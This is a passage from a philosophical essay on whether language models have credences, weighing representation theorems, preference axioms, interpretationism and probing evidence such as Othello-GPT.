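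Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, and in the mentalist sense. As evidence, they cite the confidence a model reports or how often it repeats an answer, whereas a behaviorist would cite consistent choices. Many of these researchers also want models to be honest, and point out that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities without being honest, just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Distinguishing honesty from calibration in this way makes sense only if the model could have its own level of confidence.

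This was a fair description of the field in 2024, but some newer work is closer to behaviorism. Smolin and Wilder judge belief attributions only by how well they predict a model's answers, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences in the mentalist sense. The case for it is an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated environment using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, and perhaps the best explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But the model may only have learned statistical patterns in language that produce the right words.

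Some further support comes from probes that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street reply that a probe could also succeed if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth. That seems a far-fetched explanation of how a model represents the capital of France. Their stronger reply is that a model might represent sentences as true or false without representing any degree of confidence in them.

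Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods would find credences if models had them. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, a researcher might infer that it is about 95% confident, but that frequency depends on the sampling temperature. If the runs used a temperature of 1 and the model's only other answer was one other name, the same scores would produce "Fincher" about 81% of the time at a temperature of 2 and about 99.7% at 0.5. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be the natural choice. Even at that temperature, nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's credences.

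Choices between bets avoid part of this problem. When a model answers without reasoning first, the number of tickets at which it is equally likely to choose either option is the same at every temperature, because the two options have equal scores there. This is a reason to treat preferences as good evidence of credences, but it doesn't show that preferences constitute credences.

### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

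In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda pointed out that preferences satisfying the axioms are also consistent with degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability. The theorems rule out such degrees of belief only if we already assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

On the usual description, the walker with the umbrella has credences of 0.7 in a dry day and 0.3 in rain, and multiplies each utility by the matching credence. On another description, the walker's degrees of belief are the squares of those numbers, 0.49 and 0.09, and the walker multiplies each utility by the square root of the matching degree of belief. Leaving the umbrella is then worth √0.49 × 1 + √0.09 × 0 = 0.7, and taking it is worth 0.6, as before. The two descriptions agree about every choice the walker could face. But 0.49 and 0.09 add up to 0.58 rather than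 1, so they are not probabilities.

Instead of squaring the credences, Meacham and Weisberg use the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.7 into about 1.33 and 0.3 into about −0.57. Any function that preserves the order of the credences will work if we adjust the decision rule to match. Unlike the alternatives that state-dependent utility allows, these functions don't change the agent's utilities or which of two events it considers more likely.

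One reply is that 0.7 and 0.49 describe the same state of mind, as 20°C and 68°F describe the same temperature. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda takes this view and holds that only the features shared by all the descriptions are real. On this view, it is a fact that the walker thinks a dry day is more likely than rain, but not that the walker is 70% confident of a dry day.

Meacham and Weisberg object that we need more than the order. With the order alone, we couldn't say that one person is more confident than another, or that someone thinks one thing much more likely than another. Such differences seem to explain behavior. You can choose without thinking between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. Language models may show something similar in how often they choose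 each of two bets, since their choices split more evenly when the bets are almost equally good.

We can keep the comparison with temperature without going as far as Zynda. If we translate the decision rule along with the numbers, no information is lost, because anyone who knows the rule can turn 0.49 back into 0.7. "The walker is 70% confident" is then a true statement on the usual scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* attempts a general account of when two such descriptions are different ways of saying the same thing. The squared beliefs would be a real alternative only if something other than the walker's choices distinguished them from the usual ones.

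In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, which a change of scale can't explain away, Sherlock Holmes satisfies the axioms and maximizes expected utility. We then replace his beliefs and values with those of his enemy Moriarty but leave his preferences as they were. The theorem still assigns him his old credences, although he no longer has them. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to a bank machine, which we can represent as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one.

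Holmes's case is outlandish, but a developer could do something similar by training a language model on the recorded bets of an investor who is 33% confident of rain, until the model bets the same way. A theorem would then assign the model a credence of 0.33 in rain, but that might be the investor's credence and not the model's. Someone who thinks preferences constitute credences can reply that if the match extended to every choice the model could ever face, the model could have no separate credence of its own. That depends on whether a model's internal workings, or its responses to evidence, can give it a credence that its preferences don't show.

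### People break the axioms too

Meacham and Weisberg's main objection is that premise 1 implies that human beings have no credences, since their preferences don't fit the axioms. Many people, for example, will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more direct violation in the early 1970s. People often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a long shot at a bigger prize, but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $5. Their preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity: they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, value the long shot the same as $5, prefer $5 to $4, and value $4 the same as the safer bet.

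We could try to save the axioms by putting everything that influences a choice into the utilities. Perhaps the shopper gets special satisfaction from saving 20%. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes utility uninteresting, because it becomes whatever is left over once we subtract belief from preference, including every passing impulse. They mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. We would ordinarily say that disgust interfered with their acting on a belief, not that their considered values favor leaving.

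A defender of premise 1 could accept the result and say that people have no determinate credences, only a rough sense of how likely things are. This isn't absurd, because hardly anyone can say whether they are 31% or 33% confident of rain. But it makes the sceptical argument much less interesting, because a model with no determinate credence that a patient has kidney disease would be no different in that respect from any human doctor.

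Premise 1 might also rule out credences in language models without any experiment. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that a system that works by predicting the next word will inevitably state incoherent probabilities and have intransitive preferences. If so, no such system could satisfy the axioms, however capable it became. People can't satisfy them either, so the requirement would be a poor way to find out which people or language models have credences.

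One could also weaken the premise to the claim that if an agent did satisfy the axioms, the theorem would correctly describe its credences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we have no evidence about such agents. They might maximize expected utility, but they might also follow some other rule or have state-dependent utilities. Language models make such agents a less remote possibility, since Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues have fine-tuned small models to be more consistent. But fine-tuning could also change a model's credences, so we couldn't infer the original model's credences from the trained model's choices.

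### Believing without wanting

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to premise 1 on different grounds in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences. The monk might look at the clouds and think rain likely, without minding whether it rains or wanting to win anything by being right. Since he is indifferent between all outcomes, every probability function fits his preferences equally well. If preferences constituted credences, he would have no determinate credences. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic notion that we can't define in terms of preference.

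One reply is that the monk does have dispositions. If he came to want a bicycle, he would bet on rain to get one. But whatever made him want a bicycle might also change his beliefs. It is also natural to think he would bet on rain because he already thought it likely.

A more radical reply is that belief and desire depend on each other. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. On this view, someone with no desires would have no beliefs, and we only think we can imagine the monk because we give him a few ordinary desires without noticing.

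A language model that has had only pretraining is the closest real case to the monk. It continues whatever text it gets. Given the start of an investor's diary, it writes the choices an investor would make, and given the start of a monk's diary, it may write no choices at all. Any preferences in the text seem to belong to the supposed writer. Forcing such a model to choose doesn't reveal an orderly ranking either, since the pretrained version of GLM-4.5 did worst in Ajayi and colleagues' test for reversals.

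Training made such a model good at predicting text, but it doesn't follow that the model wants to predict text well. Similarly, evolution made people good at passing on their genes, but that doesn't mean they want to. When the model runs, nothing rewards it for a good prediction.

Yet models trained only to predict can have internal states that resemble beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without rules or pictures of the board. Using probes, Li and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Memorizing games doesn't explain this well. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all games with one of those openings out of training, the network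 did just as well on them.

Keeling and Street's doubt about degrees of confidence still applies, since a square is black, white or empty. Work by Shai and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein also describe, comes closer to answering it. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by a hidden process, and the best predictions required tracking how likely each hidden state was.

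Suppose, for example, that someone secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. After one head, the probability that the first coin was picked is 0.8. After two heads, it is about 0.94. The chance that the next toss lands heads is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. An ideal predictor of the tosses needs something equivalent to a credence about which coin was picked. In Shai and colleagues' networks, the geometry of the internal activity matched the probabilities that an ideal predictor would have.

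These states depend on evidence and come in degrees. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* uses the same four standards for beliefs as Herrmann and Levinstein. Even the standard of use requires only that a representation help produce the system's output, so a representation in a network without preferences can meet it.

Whether we should call the states credences is less clear. On Stalnaker's view, they only carry information. But suppose a developer trains Othello-GPT to win without changing the part of the network that represents the board. Stalnaker's view implies that the network gains beliefs about the squares only through this training. It seems more natural to say that it now has a use for what it already believed. The example doesn't refute premise 1, but it shows that much of what credences do can happen without a preference ordering.

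### Making the best sense of behavior

The best defense of a link between credences and behavior is interpretationism, which doesn't require preferences to fit the axioms exactly. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions sufficiently well.

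*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a language agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act. The agent has a long series of conversations over a day, and a party gradually takes shape. The conversations have little to connect them unless we suppose that the agent wants to hold a party.

Interpretationism answers Meacham and Weisberg's worry about people, since the shopper who won't cross town for a cheaper computer is still mostly intelligible. It also keeps the idea that belief depends on what an agent is disposed to do. But "sufficiently well" needs explaining. Meacham and Weisberg point out that if we understand approximation loosely enough, every agent approximately maximizes expected utility. If we describe the bank machine as a tireless teller, we can predict very accurately that it will hand over the right amount of cash.

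Smolin and Wilder face a version of this problem. They note that if the rule connecting a model's hidden number to its answers is flexible enough, one number can encode any behavior. For example, the number's binary digits could list the answers to 13 yes-or-no decisions, which would fit perfectly without explaining anything. Their simple formula avoids this by requiring the chance of acting to rise with the number, and a more flexible formula did not predict new cases noticeably better. This result is much better evidence than a fit alone. There is no similar evidence for the bank machine, because a list of what each button does would predict its behavior just as well as the story about the teller.

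Meacham and Weisberg also object that expected utility theory is an interesting approximation of people's preferences only if no rival theory of the same kind does better, and psychologists have several that do. In prospect theory, for instance, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give distorted weights to probabilities. An interpretationist can answer that many of these theories still attribute beliefs to people, so we can reject expected utility without rejecting credences. But different theories may attribute different credences to the same person.

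### One assignment or many

Take the model from the discussion of Ellsberg that treats a bet on rain as equal to 25 tickets out of 100 and a bet against rain as equal to 65. No single probability fits both choices, but several assignments come close or fit with a different decision rule:

| Interpretation | Credence in rain |
|---|---|
| The model maximizes expected utility but makes errors, and we choose the credence with the smallest squared errors | 0.30 |
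| The model values every bet with unknown chances 10% too low | 0.28 |
| The model judges each bet by its lowest expected utility (maxmin) | No single credence, but a range from 0.25 to 0.35 |

An interpretationist could say that the best of these gives the model's credence, or that the model's credences have only the features they all share. They all put the probability of rain at roughly 30%, which is enough for most purposes. The choices don't establish the second decimal place, so reporting 0.28 would be too precise.

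The scale itself is less secure. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities, because their choices vary with the hidden number in an orderly way but their thresholds don't match the instructions. The best description of such a model's beliefs may be a ranking by likelihood, with a rough idea of the distances between the ranks.

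If utility can depend on the state, rival assignments of credences and utilities fit the same preferences exactly. Accepting approximate fit doesn't help to choose between them, since it can only add candidates.

David Lewis's version of interpretationism, set out in the 1974 essay *Radical Interpretation*, requires an interpretation to be charitable as well as to make a person's behavior rational. A charitable interpretation gives the person the beliefs and desires that someone with their history ought to have. Charity rules out the silly assignments, such as one on which a bicycle is worth 231 times as much in dry weather as in rain. It can also favor a credence because the model's evidence supports it.

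But someone who appeals to charity gives up premise 1, because the model's evidence and our judgments about what it is reasonable to want then help determine its credences. Charity also won't always single out one credence. In the epidemic example, suppose it is reasonable to value the hospital's donation between one and three times as much in an epidemic as otherwise. The model's indifference at 30 tickets then fits any credence in an epidemic from about 0.13 to 0.30, and choosing within that range would take evidence about how likely the model ought to think an epidemic is.
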